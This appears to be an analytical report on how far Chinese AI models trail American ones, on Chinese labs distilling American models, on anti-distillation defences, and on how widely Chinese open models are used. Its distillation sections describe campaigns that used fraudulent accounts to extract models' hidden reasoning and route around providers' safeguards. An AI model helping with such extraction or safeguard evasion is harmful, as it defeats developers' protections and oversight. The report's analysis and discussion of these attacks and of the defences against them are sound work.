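
V4-Pro may not have been China's best model. CAISI called it the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated, but two other Chinese models scored higher on the Intelligence Index, which the testing company Artificial Analysis compiles from several tests. Its *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) gave V4-Pro 52, Kimi K2.6 and a model from the phone maker Xiaomi 54 each, and GPT-5.5 60. China's overall lag in April was therefore probably a little shorter than V4-Pro's.

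CAISI is part of the American government, which has an interest in the answer. But it committed to a set of tests in advance and successfully checked DeepSeek's figure, which are good reasons to take its results seriously. CAISI's estimate is better evidence than DeepSeek's of how V4-Pro will handle unfamiliar work, though "about eight months" is a rough figure.

### Earlier Chinese models

CAISI (2025) tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025 and found it was the best Chinese model at that point, but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek's V3.1. K2 Thinking scored 93% on one mathematics test, against 92% for GPT-5. On SWE-Bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix real software faults, it scored 56%, against 67% for Anthropic's Opus 4, which was more than five months older. GLM-5.2 came closer in June 2026, with CAISI rating it about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which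 OpenAI had released six months earlier.

On Epoch AI's index, every model that set a new high from 2023 to about the end of 2025 was American, and Chinese models trailed by seven months on average. The gap was never shorter than four months and once reached 14.

Epoch AI's shorter estimates compare open models with closed ones. *Open-weight models* lists an average lag of three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. By then the best open models were Chinese, so this is nearly the same as comparing the two countries. The May figure corresponds to a gap of eight points. According to Epoch AI, the best models have gained about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, gaining eight points would take nearly seven months, compared with the four-month lag Epoch AI lists.

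The lag also varies by skill. In September 2026 Epoch AI published a test in which models answer questions about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. Open models were about seven months behind on it.

### The position in December 2026

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses Artificial Analysis' Progress Index, which is meant for comparing models over time. On 3 December, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 led with 368 points and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro had 337. An American model, Fable 5.1, had first reached K3.1 Pro's level 93 days earlier, on 1 September. The lag was 52 days when Moonshot began selling access to K3.1 Pro on 23 October, and 64 days when it published the weights on 4 November.

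K3.1 Pro looked even closer to the top American models on the day it was released. It scored 55 on the Intelligence Index, behind only Anthropic's Opus 5.5 at 58 and ahead of Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra at 53 (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Six weeks later, *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that it was 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models. American companies had released better models in between, but the two gaps may also not be on the same scale, because Artificial Analysis sometimes changes the tests in the index.

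Much of the public argument relies on figures from Artificial Analysis, which tend to show Chinese models closer to American ones than CAISI's or Epoch AI's figures do. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, the programmer yaroslavvb used the Intelligence Index to calculate that V4-Pro lagged by 2.2 months, the least of any open model up to then. CAISI put the same model eight months behind. scaling01 considers the Intelligence Index a good guide to everyday usefulness but a poor one to general ability, because short coding tasks and agent work make up 58% of it.

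| Chinese model | Scale | Estimated lag |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | CAISI (CAISI) | About 8 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Intelligence Index (yaroslavvb) | 2.2 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI (CAISI) | About 6 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Intelligence Index (yaroslavvb) | 3.4 months |
| Kimi K3 | Epoch Capabilities Index (scaling01) | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| Kimi K3 | Progress Index (Raschka) | 3.1 months when the weights came out |
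| Kimi K3 | Intelligence Index (scaling01) | 1.2 to 1.6 months |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Progress Index (Raschka) | 2.1 months when the weights came out, 3.1 on 3 December |

### Whether the gap is closing

In July, several analysts concluded from K3 that China had almost caught up. Shen (2026), in *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*, reported predictions that the gap could shrink to weeks. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, titled his report "China has caught up in frontier AI", according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.* Nathan Lambert was more cautious in Interconnects, guessing that the gap was now three to five months, down from earlier estimates of six to nine. Raschka's December figure is at the low end of Lambert's range.

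In the middle of the year, the AI company Doubleword's *Prediction* (2026) went further. It drew a straight line through past lags on the Intelligence Index, which would reach zero around 3 December 2026. Raschka measured 93 days on that same date.

The gap seems to move in cycles, so a straight line is a doubtful guide to it. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, an analysis for the research company SemiAnalysis, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) divide the history of language models into three eras. Each began when a closed developer found a new way to make models more useful and pulled ahead, and the others then worked out how to do the same. Open models took about eight and a half months to match OpenAI's o1-preview, the first reasoning model, and just under five to match Opus 4.5, which Cloutier and colleagues treat as the first reliable agent. They conclude that the time open models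 need to catch up halves with each era.

Three eras are very few to base a rule on. The figures also measure how long open models took to match the first model of each era, and by then the leading developers had advanced further. Still, they fit other signs that followers are catching up faster. On Raschka's scale, DeepSeek's R1 was 130 days behind when it came out in January 2025, compared with 95 days for K3 and 64 for K3.1 Pro.

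Forecasts of whether Chinese models will overtake American ones depend heavily on the index used. Extending the trends from July, scaling01 projected that Chinese models would move ahead in late 2027 on the Intelligence Index but never on Epoch AI's index. One likely reason is that the Intelligence Index stops at 100, so the leaders earn fewer points for the same improvement as they approach the top and seem to slow down.

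The lag has probably shrunk by a month or two since the spring of 2026, mostly because of Moonshot. But it has not declined steadily, and another American advance like o1-preview could widen it again.

### American models that the public can't use

All these estimates measure the lag from an American model's public release, but its developer had the model earlier. GPT-4 finished training 218 days before OpenAI released it, according to Cloutier and colleagues. Anthropic's employees had Mythos by 24 February 2026, trusted customers got it on 7 April, and the public got a similar model, Fable 5, only in June.

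If Anthropic had a model as good as Fable 5.1 two months before releasing it, then K3.1 Pro was about five months behind what Anthropic could do, rather than three. But Moonshot must also have had K3.1 Pro for some time before releasing it, so only the difference between the two delays should be added to the three-month lag. Anthropic's delay may have been longer, since scaling01 thinks that more thorough American safety testing could account for about a month.

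Withheld models matter more for predicting when China will catch up with today's best American model. In July scaling01 estimated that Chinese developers would match Mythos between 6.6 and 12.5 months after its April release. K3.1 Pro may have matched it near the early end of that range. K3.1 Pro went on sale six and a half months after Mythos reached trusted customers, and it ranks above Fable 5 on Raschka's scale. Scaling01 considers Fable 5 roughly equal to Mythos. On a less favourable scale, K3.1 Pro might still trail Mythos.

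Withholding a model from general release doesn't always preserve a long lead, even over other American companies. CAISI measured Mythos at 80% on PortBench and GPT-5.5 at 78%, a difference well within the margin of error. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public 16 days after Mythos' limited launch.

A company choosing a model only has to compare the ones it can buy. Governments comparing the two countries' military or scientific strength also have to consider withheld models, for which they have much less evidence.

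### What a few months mean for a user

METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures how long a skilled person would need for the tasks a model can do. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) used METR's data to estimate that open models were 4.4 months behind closed ones in September. The length of task that closed models could complete with a 50% success rate was doubling every 5.5 months, so this lag meant closed models could handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as open models could.

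Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and campaigns for open software, concludes that the choice matters mainly for tasks of eight to twelve hours, because either kind of model can do shorter tasks and neither can do longer ones. This oversimplifies, because a model working at the limit of its ability fails half the time, and the stronger model will still fail less often on somewhat shorter tasks.

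Some differences are larger than a lag of a few months suggests. Mozilla reports that on a test of finding several facts hidden in a million-token document, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro found 89% of them and V4-Pro found 41%. Fable 5 led K3 by 92 points on a test of professional office work, which on the usual scale for such contests means judges would prefer Fable 5's work about 63% of the time. But K3 ranked first at building the visible parts of websites. Developers supplied most of the figures Mozilla used, so small differences between models deserve little weight.

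Cloutier and colleagues found that K3 scored higher than Fable 5 on their own set of tests, but they preferred Fable for their daily work. They attribute this to Anthropic's better software around the model and to the limits of benchmarks as a guide to real work.

### Price per token and price per task

In July, Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) quoted Mozilla's technology chief, Raffi Krikorian, as saying that cheaper models can cost up to 50 times less for routine tasks. A figure that large comes from comparing a cheap model with a top American one, but American companies sell cheap models too.

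For a fairer comparison, CAISI looked for American models about as good as V4-Pro at a similar price per token, and only GPT-5.4 mini qualified. Which of the two was cheaper to use cannot be determined from list prices alone. DeepSeek charged more for new input, at $1.74 per million tokens against OpenAI's $0.75, but less for output, at $3.48 against $4.50. It also charged about a fifth as much as OpenAI for input that its servers had recently processed, which lowers the bill for long tasks in which the model rereads the same material at every step.

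The cost of a task also depends on how many tokens the model uses, so CAISI measured the total cost of tasks that both models solved. V4-Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53% lower to 41% higher. The savings were much smaller than the difference in per-token prices. Even so, this was progress for DeepSeek, whose models had trailed American ones on both cost and performance when CAISI compared them in September 2025.

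The discount has also narrowed for the best Chinese models. In January Kimi K2.5 cost a quarter as much per token as GPT-5.2. K3.1 Pro costs $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, which Willison notes is half the price of Opus 5.5 but the same as OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol. DeepSeek raised its output prices by a factor of 2.3 to 4.6 in August. In July scaling01 judged that K3 used more tokens than American models to answer. If K3.1 Pro used twice as many tokens as Opus 5.5, it would cost the customer the same.

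CAISI's cost comparison leaves out failures, which can matter more than either model's price. Suppose a closed model costs $10 per attempt and succeeds nine times in ten, while a Chinese one costs $5 and succeeds six times in ten. Each success costs about $11 with the closed model and $8 with the Chinese one. If an engineer also spends $20 worth of time checking each attempt, the closed model becomes cheaper, at about $33 per success against $42. Chinese models therefore offer the best value on easy work that needs little checking, such as sorting customer messages.

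### What would settle the question

The most useful evidence would be a test of K3.1 Pro and the leading American models on new, private tasks covering ordinary office work as well as programming and science. The testers would commit to the tasks in advance and publish them afterwards for others to check. Each developer would choose the software around its own model, with the same spending limit per task, and the testers would count the human time spent on failures. CAISI could run such a test, but the assessment of K3 it carried out with UK AISI in July covered only hacking.

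If K3.1 Pro matched Fable 5.1 on those tasks, the three-month estimate would hold for unfamiliar work too. If it only matched American models from the spring, the true lag would be closer to the one CAISI found for V4-Pro. Testers would have to repeat the comparison over several releases to show whether the gap was closing. To compare the two countries' capabilities and not just their released models, testers would also need developers on both sides to disclose when their unreleased models first reached each score.

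## How much of the Chinese advance comes from copying American models

Chinese developers have very probably trained on American models' answers on a large scale, and this has probably helped them stay within a few months of the frontier. Nobody has shown how much it helped. American companies and agencies have published counts of what Chinese developers took, but these can't show how much worse the Chinese models would have been without it. How much it helped matters to anyone relying on new Chinese models, because American companies are now trying to stop the practice.

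### How distillation works

In distillation, a developer collects answers from a strong model, the teacher, and trains its own model, the student, to predict them. The word originally meant training the student to match the probability the teacher gives to each possible next token. A developer with the teacher's weights can do this, but an API doesn't reveal enough, as Nathan Lambert explained in February 2026 in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* The disputed practice is therefore closer to using someone else's model to write training data.

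The most useful data are reasoning traces, the working a model writes out before it answers. The trace for a hard mathematics problem contains all the steps that led to an answer, which may be only a single number. American developers now mostly hide the traces or show customers a summary. To test how much this matters, OpenAI trained copies of one model on either exact traces or summaries, and those trained on exact traces generally scored higher on cybersecurity tests, according to 新智元's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026), a Chinese report on OpenAI's findings.

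Distillation helps most with skills that the student model's developer has no good way to train on its own. In February, Lambert thought Claude was a valuable teacher because it was unusually good at long agentic tasks, though he expected other models to catch up within months. The results are unpredictable, and training on a strong teacher's answers sometimes makes the student worse. Anthropic says its safeguards don't carry over to the student.

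Distillation is least able to replace large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks many times and training strengthens whatever worked. The model has to learn from its own attempts, and generating them takes most of the computing power. A developer can use a teacher model to give its own model a good start, but then has to do the reinforcement learning itself. A distilled model can also surpass its teacher. Anthropic's mid-sized Sonnet model was once better than its larger Opus model, and Lambert attributes much of that to distillation from Opus.

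All the big developers distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper ones. Distilling another company's model is also lawful if its owner allows it, and the licences of many open models do. American developers of closed models forbid customers to use the models' answers to build competing models, but Lambert knew of no action against smaller developers who had broken this rule.

In *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, Fedasiuk (2026) considers a ban on distillation unenforceable because any legitimate customer can turn a model's answers into training data. He therefore wants Washington to punish fraud, such as the use of false accounts, rather than distillation itself.

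### The American government's accusation

On 8 September 2026 the National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models without permission since at least late 2024. Their joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2026), names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, Z.ai and StepFun, a smaller Shanghai developer. The agencies allege that the six took "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges" (each a request and the model's response) from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge.

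The agencies' most important claim is that distillation is "the core—not merely a supplement" of these companies' strategy. They infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, but the inference is weak because a company can collect a lot of data and gain little from it. Other American statements are more modest. Anthropic wrote in February that Chinese advances depended "in significant part" on American models. In April the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said the copies did not match the originals' full abilities, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026).

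The agencies list 12 American models that DeepSeek supposedly used to train V3 and R1, but most of them, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out months after V3 (December 2024) and R1 (January 2025). The agencies may mean the updated versions that DeepSeek published during 2025. Even so, DeepSeek could not have used most of the listed models to train the original R1, the release that made it famous.

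Moonshot could have trained Kimi K3 on "significant" data from Claude Fable 5, as claimed, but it had little time to do so. Fable 5 became publicly available in June 2026 and Moonshot announced K3 on 16 July, so Moonshot could have used the data only late in training. The list for Moonshot also includes OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, an open model that anyone can download.

The agencies also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data. But the data may not have cost much to buy. At $10 per million tokens, ten billion tokens would cost $100,000. The omission is serious only if one counts what DeepSeek would have spent to produce equally good data without a stronger model to learn from, which could be far more.

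### The American companies' evidence

Anthropic has published the most on this subject. In February, its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of holding more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In September, its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) extended the accusations to larger campaigns and more companies.

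| Company | American models it used, according to NSA, CISA and FBI | Exchanges with Claude, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Claude, GPT | 151 million, May to July 2026 |
| Moonshot | Claude, GPT, Gemini, Grok | 3.4 million reported in February, then 23 million, May to July 2026 |
| MiniMax | Claude, Gemini | 13 million reported in February |
| DeepSeek | Claude, GPT, Gemini, Grok | 150,000 reported in February, then 12.1 million in 14 days of July 2026 |
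| Z.ai | Claude, GPT | 3.4 million in 17 days of June and July 2026 |
| StepFun | Claude, GPT | No figure |

Anthropic linked the accounts to the companies through network addresses, payment patterns and other records of the requests. Some records matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and others led to individual researchers at DeepSeek. Other companies had seen some of the same actors on their own services. Outsiders can't check most of this, and Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses. But it isn't the only American developer to report the problem. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes an operation, first seen in early July, to extract its models' hidden reasoning. Lawfare also mentions a Google case involving 100,000 queries to Gemini.

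DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not publicly answered the February accusations when TechInformed reported them. Their silence leaves no detailed rebuttal to weigh against Anthropic's account, but it is not an admission that the accusations are true.

The amounts of data are large enough to matter. Lambert estimated 150 to 400 billion tokens for Moonshot and MiniMax together in February, assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. Olmo 3, an American open model he worked on, used about 20 billion tokens at the training stage where such data would go. He dismissed DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges as negligible, but that judgement is out of date because Anthropic later counted about 80 times as many in two weeks.

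On Lambert's assumption, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would come to between 1.5 and 3.8 trillion tokens. The amount of new training data was probably smaller. During one ten-day period, Z.ai used most of its exchanges to clean up reasoning it had already collected. Developers also used Claude to grade their models' answers and write practice tasks, which is useful but doesn't copy Claude's abilities directly.

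Anthropic also reports that Moonshot passed almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude in ten days and returned the answers as if Kimi had written them. DeepSeek did the same with some coding requests. Customers who judged Kimi by those answers were partly judging Claude. Forwarding requests to Claude can't have raised the scores CAISI measured, because CAISI runs the Chinese models on its own servers.

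The clearest link between copying and a particular skill is in GLM-5.3, the Z.ai model that government testers found so good at hacking. Anthropic says that before the release, Z.ai's researchers built hacking exercises, collected solutions from another American developer's model, and used Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade the work. They had first tried Fable but gave up because of its safeguards. Some of GLM-5.3's hacking ability therefore probably comes from American models, but Z.ai also did its own training, and nobody has measured how much each contributed.

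### Chinese research and American borrowing

Chinese developers have also made advances that they could not simply have copied. Fedasiuk, who is no defender of the Chinese companies, attributes R1's efficiency mainly to a change in reinforcement learning. He also credits Moonshot with developing its own way to coordinate many agents. Lambert thinks the Chinese companies' published research shows that they are very good at reinforcement learning despite having fewer chips. In February he did not consider distillation from American models a crucial factor in their results.

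Some of the best evidence that Chinese laboratories do more than copy American models comes from an American competitor. Thinking Machines trained its 975-billion-parameter open model, Inkling, from scratch and could have chosen any published design. It says the model's mixture-of-experts design "largely follows DeepSeek-V3", a Chinese model. DeepSeek can't have got that design by collecting a chatbot's answers.

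Thinking Machines also trained its model Inkling on a Chinese model's outputs, according to *America's Open-Model Paradox*, by the investment firm Sequoia Capital, and Thinking Machines' own account confirms it. After training Inkling on 45 trillion tokens of general data, the company first fine-tuned it on text generated by open models, including Kimi K2.5. This fine-tuning took only a small fraction of the computing power. Most of the later training was reinforcement learning, with more than 30 million attempts at tasks, and Inkling's reasoning improved throughout.

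Inkling's history suggests that the teacher model may matter less than the accusation implies, since Thinking Machines did a great deal of other work after a short round of distillation. But the computing power used for distillation is a poor measure of how useful it was. Good examples may have saved Thinking Machines months of trial and error, and Chinese developers may save as much time by training on Claude's outputs.

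Sequoia Capital takes a position between Lambert's and the government's. It credits Chinese developers with strong researchers and well-trained base models, and thinks distillation helps them with the expensive last step from a good base model to one near the frontier. It also thinks they have an unfair advantage over American open developers, who are allowed to distill Kimi but not Claude or GPT. Sequoia invests in technology companies and wants American developers to be able to buy training rights, so it has an interest in this argument. Still, its account fits both the technical limits of distillation and the effort Chinese companies have put into it. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's distillation campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its requests to that model within 24 hours, which it would be unlikely to do if distilling a newer model were of little use.

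### Whether American companies can cut off access

American developers have recently made distillation much harder. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026), early evidence suggests that new methods have cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99%. In an internal OpenAI test, the success rate of attempts to extract hidden reasoning from earlier prompts fell from 54% for GPT-6 Astra to 0.2% for GPT-6.2 Astra, according to O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*. OpenAI has also closed thousands of linked accounts in some weeks and tens of thousands in others.

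A 90 to 99 percent fall in the data collected may not reduce its benefit by as much. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) found that some defences look effective immediately after distillation but fail once the student model goes through reinforcement learning. After that training, data that was easy to get through APIs improved the student's reasoning as much as the full hidden traces did. OpenAI's student models still did better with exact traces after light reinforcement learning. Chinese developers do a lot of reinforcement learning, so the paper's result may apply to them better than OpenAI's does. The paper came out in September, before Anthropic and OpenAI announced their latest results.

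One company's defences can also push distillers towards another company's models, as seems to have happened when Z.ai gave up on Fable. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that Anthropic has asked other developers and cloud companies to adopt similar protections for this reason.

The defences cause problems for ordinary customers. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that the company's newest models return an error if a developer's software changes the earlier part of a conversation containing Claude's hidden reasoning. Many legitimate programs do this to shorten long conversations, so their developers have to rewrite them or let Claude continue without its earlier reasoning, which can use many more tokens. O'Shei objects that customers pay for the reasoning and need it to notice when an agent is going wrong. The American agencies recommend subtly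 altering the answers given to suspected distillers. This could be worse for a legitimate customer suspected by mistake, who might never find out.

### What it means for dependence

A manufacturer that plans to move to each new Qwen version depends on Alibaba's willingness to publish it. If Qwen's improvements come largely from Claude, the manufacturer also depends on Alibaba's access to Claude, which Anthropic is trying to end. If Alibaba lost that access, new versions would arrive later or improve less, even if Beijing and Alibaba wanted to keep publishing them.

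If Chinese developers rely mainly on their own research, blocking distillation would change little, and the supply of Chinese open models would depend more on the developers' chips, money and willingness to publish. Fedasiuk expects blocking distillation to slow Chinese progress but not stop it, which seems the most likely outcome. A slowdown would matter most to users who need a model near the frontier.

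Limits on chips may also make distillation more attractive. Lambert describes it as a shortcut to more computing power, because a developer can pay for a rival's answers instead of buying the chips to generate its own data. Anthropic replies that large-scale distillation needs advanced chips too. Both can be right, since the developer still needs chips to train its model on those answers.

An experiment would be the most direct way to measure how much copying contributes. A laboratory could take a Chinese base model from before fine-tuning and train two copies with the same computing power, one on data from closed American models and the other on data from open models alone. Both copies would need extensive reinforcement learning before the comparison, because Javaheri and colleagues found that early differences can disappear. The laboratory would need the American developer's permission,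 but Anthropic and OpenAI already run distillation experiments and could do this one themselves.

The new defences may provide a less controlled test. If copying matters a great deal, Chinese models trained mainly on data collected after October should fall further behind in coding and agent work, which distillers targeted most heavily. Kimi K3.1 Pro came out too soon to show this, since Moonshot announced it only 11 days after Anthropic described its defences. A growing lag could also result from an American breakthrough or a shortage of chips in China. Comparing Chinese models with American open ones would help to rule out a breakthrough by a closed developer, which would leave both behind. The comparison would be imperfect, though, because American developers such as Thinking Machines learn from Chinese models and might slow down with them.

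## How widely Chinese models are used

The effect of a slowdown in Chinese releases would depend on how many people use the models. Chinese models lead other open models on most measures of use. But open models account for a minority of AI use, at least in the United States, and some of the most striking figures in this debate exclude closed models. Nobody has a full count, because companies that download a model don't have to report how they use it.

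### Downloads

*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 of the main open language models on Hugging Face. Total downloads rose from 339 million in March 2025 to 2.04 billion a year later. Over the same year, downloads of Chinese models rose from 97 million to 1.15 billion, and those of American models from 177 million to 723 million. The Chinese total overtook the American one in the summer of 2025.

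These figures count any request for a model's files as a download, whether it comes from a person or a program. They exaggerate the use of small models, because automated software tests may fetch the same one repeatedly. They also miss much of the heaviest use, because a company may download a model once and then serve millions of customers from its own machines. Downloads from other sites, such as China's ModelScope, are not included.

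China's lead owes a lot to small models. Alibaba's Qwen family accounts for 942 million of the 1.15 billion Chinese downloads. In February 2026, six Qwen3 models with 8 billion parameters or fewer had about as many downloads as all the tracked models from Z.ai, MiniMax, Moonshot, Mistral, Nvidia and OpenAI put together. When Lambert and Brand sorted models by size in May, American models came first in four of the seven classes:

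| Parameters | Most downloaded model | Developer | Downloads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 billion | Qwen3-0.6B | Alibaba | 108 million |
| 1–5 billion | Qwen3-VL-2B | Alibaba | 206.8 million |
| 7–9 billion | Llama 3.1 8B | Meta | 152.4 million |
| 10–50 billion | gpt-oss-20b | OpenAI | 68.3 million |
| 50–100 billion | Llama 3.1 70B | Meta | 21.6 million |
| 100–250 billion | gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI | 37.8 million |
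| Over 250 billion | DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 24.8 million |

These totals favour older models such as Llama 3.1, released in 2024. Age doesn't explain the success of OpenAI's two models, which came out only in August 2025.

Other estimates of China's share of downloads are lower than the 56% implied by Lambert and Brand's totals. Quartz cites Meinhardt and colleagues' figure of 17.1% for the year to August 2025, compared with 15.8% for American developers. It also cites a more recent figure of 41% from Hugging Face. The estimates differ partly because Lambert and Brand count only the main language models, leaving out image generators and many small specialised tools. The House chairmen also used the 41% figure in November and described it as covering the preceding year. Hugging Face had published it by the spring, so it probably covers an earlier year than their readers would assume.

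### Derivatives

Making a derivative of a model takes more effort than downloading it, so derivatives are a better sign that people have found the model useful. Lambert and Brand found that China's share of new derivatives on Hugging Face rose from 10% in November 2023 to 70% in February 2026. Almost all of that 70% came from Qwen. Europe's share fell from 58% to 4% over roughly the same period, as developers moved on from Mistral's early models.

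February 2026 may have been an unusually good month for Chinese models, because Alibaba released Qwen3.5 then. But Qwen's share had been at least 40% since the previous May, and even 40% is far more than any other model family's share.

Lambert and Brand include any derivative with more than five downloads, so a student's experiment can count as much as a model behind a commercial product. Their count excludes companies' private versions, such as Airbnb's. Totals also vary with the definition. Quartz gives more than 113,000 derivatives of Qwen, or more than 200,000 counting everything on the site tagged Qwen. The apparent doubling since Luong's estimate of 100,000 may therefore come mostly from a change in what people count.

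### Tokens on OpenRouter

OpenRouter is a marketplace where software developers can access hundreds of open and closed models. It records how many tokens each model processes, which is a closer measure of use than download counts. Lambert and Brand found that Chinese models' share of the tokens processed by open models rose from 2.8% to 72.7% in the 14 months to January 2026.

That share covers only the ten most used open models each month. In OpenRouter's study of 100 trillion tokens, which included closed models, Chinese open models averaged about 13% of weekly use over the year studied, according to Quartz. In some weeks they came close to 30%. By March 2026, seven of the ten most popular models on OpenRouter were Chinese, so their share has probably grown since the study.

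OpenRouter's customers are also unlike most AI users. The service is most useful to developers who want to compare models, switch between them and keep costs down, and these are the people most likely to try a cheap new Chinese model. Large companies that have contracts with OpenAI or Anthropic have little need for it. People chatting in the ChatGPT or Gemini apps don't use it, and neither do companies that host their own models.

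*How China Is Winning the Global AI Race* (2026) called Kimi K2.6 "the most widely used AI in the world" because it had topped OpenRouter's ranking for two weeks. The ranking can't support that claim because it counts only usage through OpenRouter. In a March survey cited by Quartz, 36% of Americans said they used ChatGPT every week, and none of those conversations would have appeared in the ranking.

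The same data show that OpenRouter's customers change models quickly. Meta's share of open-model tokens was 37.4% in January 2025, but by August Meta had dropped out of the top ten. Xiaomi released MiMo-V2-Flash in December 2025 and had a 27.2% share in January 2026. Customers who switch this quickly don't depend much on any one developer, though losing Chinese models as a group might still affect them.

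### Scientific papers

Researchers usually state which model they used, so their papers are a rare public record of model choices. For *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, Dunivin (2026) searched 21 million articles for the names of language models. Software then separated papers on research done with a model from those that only mentioned one or had their text polished by one. Dunivin used a Chinese model, DeepSeek's V4-Flash, to label the examples that trained this software.

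Among papers from the first half of 2026 that relied on a single model family, 44% used an open-weight model. Chinese models made up 60.5% of that open-weight use, so they appeared in about 27% of the single-family papers. OpenAI's GPT family appeared in 44%, down from 81% in 2023. Dunivin treats the single-family papers separately because their authors had to choose one model for a job, whereas a paper comparing many models will include Qwen almost by default.

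Much of the use of Chinese models was in China. After adjusting for date and field, Dunivin estimated that papers with a lead or final author at a Chinese institution had a 37.1% chance of using a Chinese open model in 2026. For papers with no apparent link to China, the figure was 9.2%, up from 0.3% in 2023. The split is approximate because Dunivin could establish an author's country for only about 40% of the 2026 papers that used Qwen. Papers appear months after the work they describe, so they probably understate the use of recent models such as Kimi K2.6.

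### The claim about 80% of American start-ups

Quartz also repeats an estimate that around 80% of American AI start-ups use Chinese open models. The number seems to come from Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. The Economist quoted him in August 2025 as saying there was an 80% chance that entrepreneurs pitching their companies to the firm were using a Chinese open-source model.

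The 80% therefore refers only to start-ups that approached one investment firm, and it is one investor's impression. In Interconnects' *On China's open source AI trajectory*, Lambert took Casado to be talking about companies the firm had already invested in, and cited the remark as support for his view that most American start-ups begin with Chinese models. Lambert also notes that Casado campaigns for more investment in American open models, a cause that a high figure would support.

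The quotation also doesn't make clear whether Casado meant all these start-ups or only those that use open models. If a quarter of them used open models and 80% of that quarter chose a Chinese one, only 20% of all the start-ups would be using Chinese models. Casado may well have been right about the companies he meets, but his remark can't support a claim about American start-ups in general.

### Open and closed models compared

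Ramp, an American company that handles other businesses' spending, can see which AI services its customers pay for. *Chinese open-source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (Nolan, 2026) reports Ramp's figures for July. Of the businesses that spent money on AI, 6.1% paid a platform that serves open models, up from 4.5% in January, while 43.5% paid Anthropic and 39.7% paid OpenAI. Ramp's lead economist, Ara Kharazian, found that the growth of open models had not yet reduced spending on either company.

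The 6.1% includes businesses that use only American open models, but it leaves out companies that host Chinese models themselves. It may also leave out companies that use Chinese models through Amazon, Microsoft or Google's cloud services, because the charge is part of an ordinary cloud bill.

Spending also understates how much open models are used, because they are cheaper. At the January prices of $4.81 per million tokens for GPT-5.2 and $1.20 for Kimi K2.5, a company that spent 90% of its AI budget on GPT-5.2 and 10% on Kimi would process about 31% of its tokens with Kimi.

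Ramp's data also suggest that Chinese models have room to grow. Fable 5 made up only 6% of the tokens that businesses bought from Anthropic, and Kharazian argues that most businesses won't pay extra for the best model when a cheaper one is good enough. If so, a Chinese model a few months behind the frontier could do much of the work they now pay American companies for.

Consumers overwhelmingly choose American services. The five most visited AI services in the United States in the spring were all American, according to Quartz. Worldwide, the consumer market can shift quickly. Quartz cites a RAND finding that Chinese models' share once rose from 3% to 13% in two months. RAND estimated that American models received 93% of visits in August 2025, which means Chinese models received at most 7%.

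American closed models therefore have most of the paid business market and nearly all of the consumer market in the United States. The main unknown is how much companies use open models on their own machines. Open models have a 44% share among scientific papers that use a single model family, which suggests that such use could be substantial where users have technical skills and small budgets, but most businesses don't resemble research groups.

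### Airbnb, DoorDash and Cursor

The three companies in the House inquiry use Chinese models in different ways. Airbnb has an assistant for guests and hosts, and a customised Qwen model that summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day. Both run on a provider's servers in the United States. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said publicly in October 2025 that the company was "relying a lot" on Qwen, and the chairmen cited that remark when they opened their inquiry, according to the Washington Examiner's *House GOP launches investigation into Airbnb over use of Chinese AI models* (2026).

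On 6 July 2026, DoorDash co-founder Andy Fang also volunteered on X that the company's AI code reviewer used Kimi K2.6 for simpler work and Anthropic's Fable 5 for harder work. DoorDash's research team said that in its own tests this pair performed better than the Anthropic models it had been using, and cost less. The chairmen's letter arrived 25 days later, according to ComplexDiscovery's *DoorDash AI inquiry turns model selection into a governance test*. DoorDash has paid no Chinese developer, so it must either run the models itself or get them through another host.

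DoorDash's count of 25 Chinese model families includes any family on which it had spent at least $5,000 in computing and operating costs. That is a small sum for a company of its size, so some of the 25 may have been little more than serious trials.

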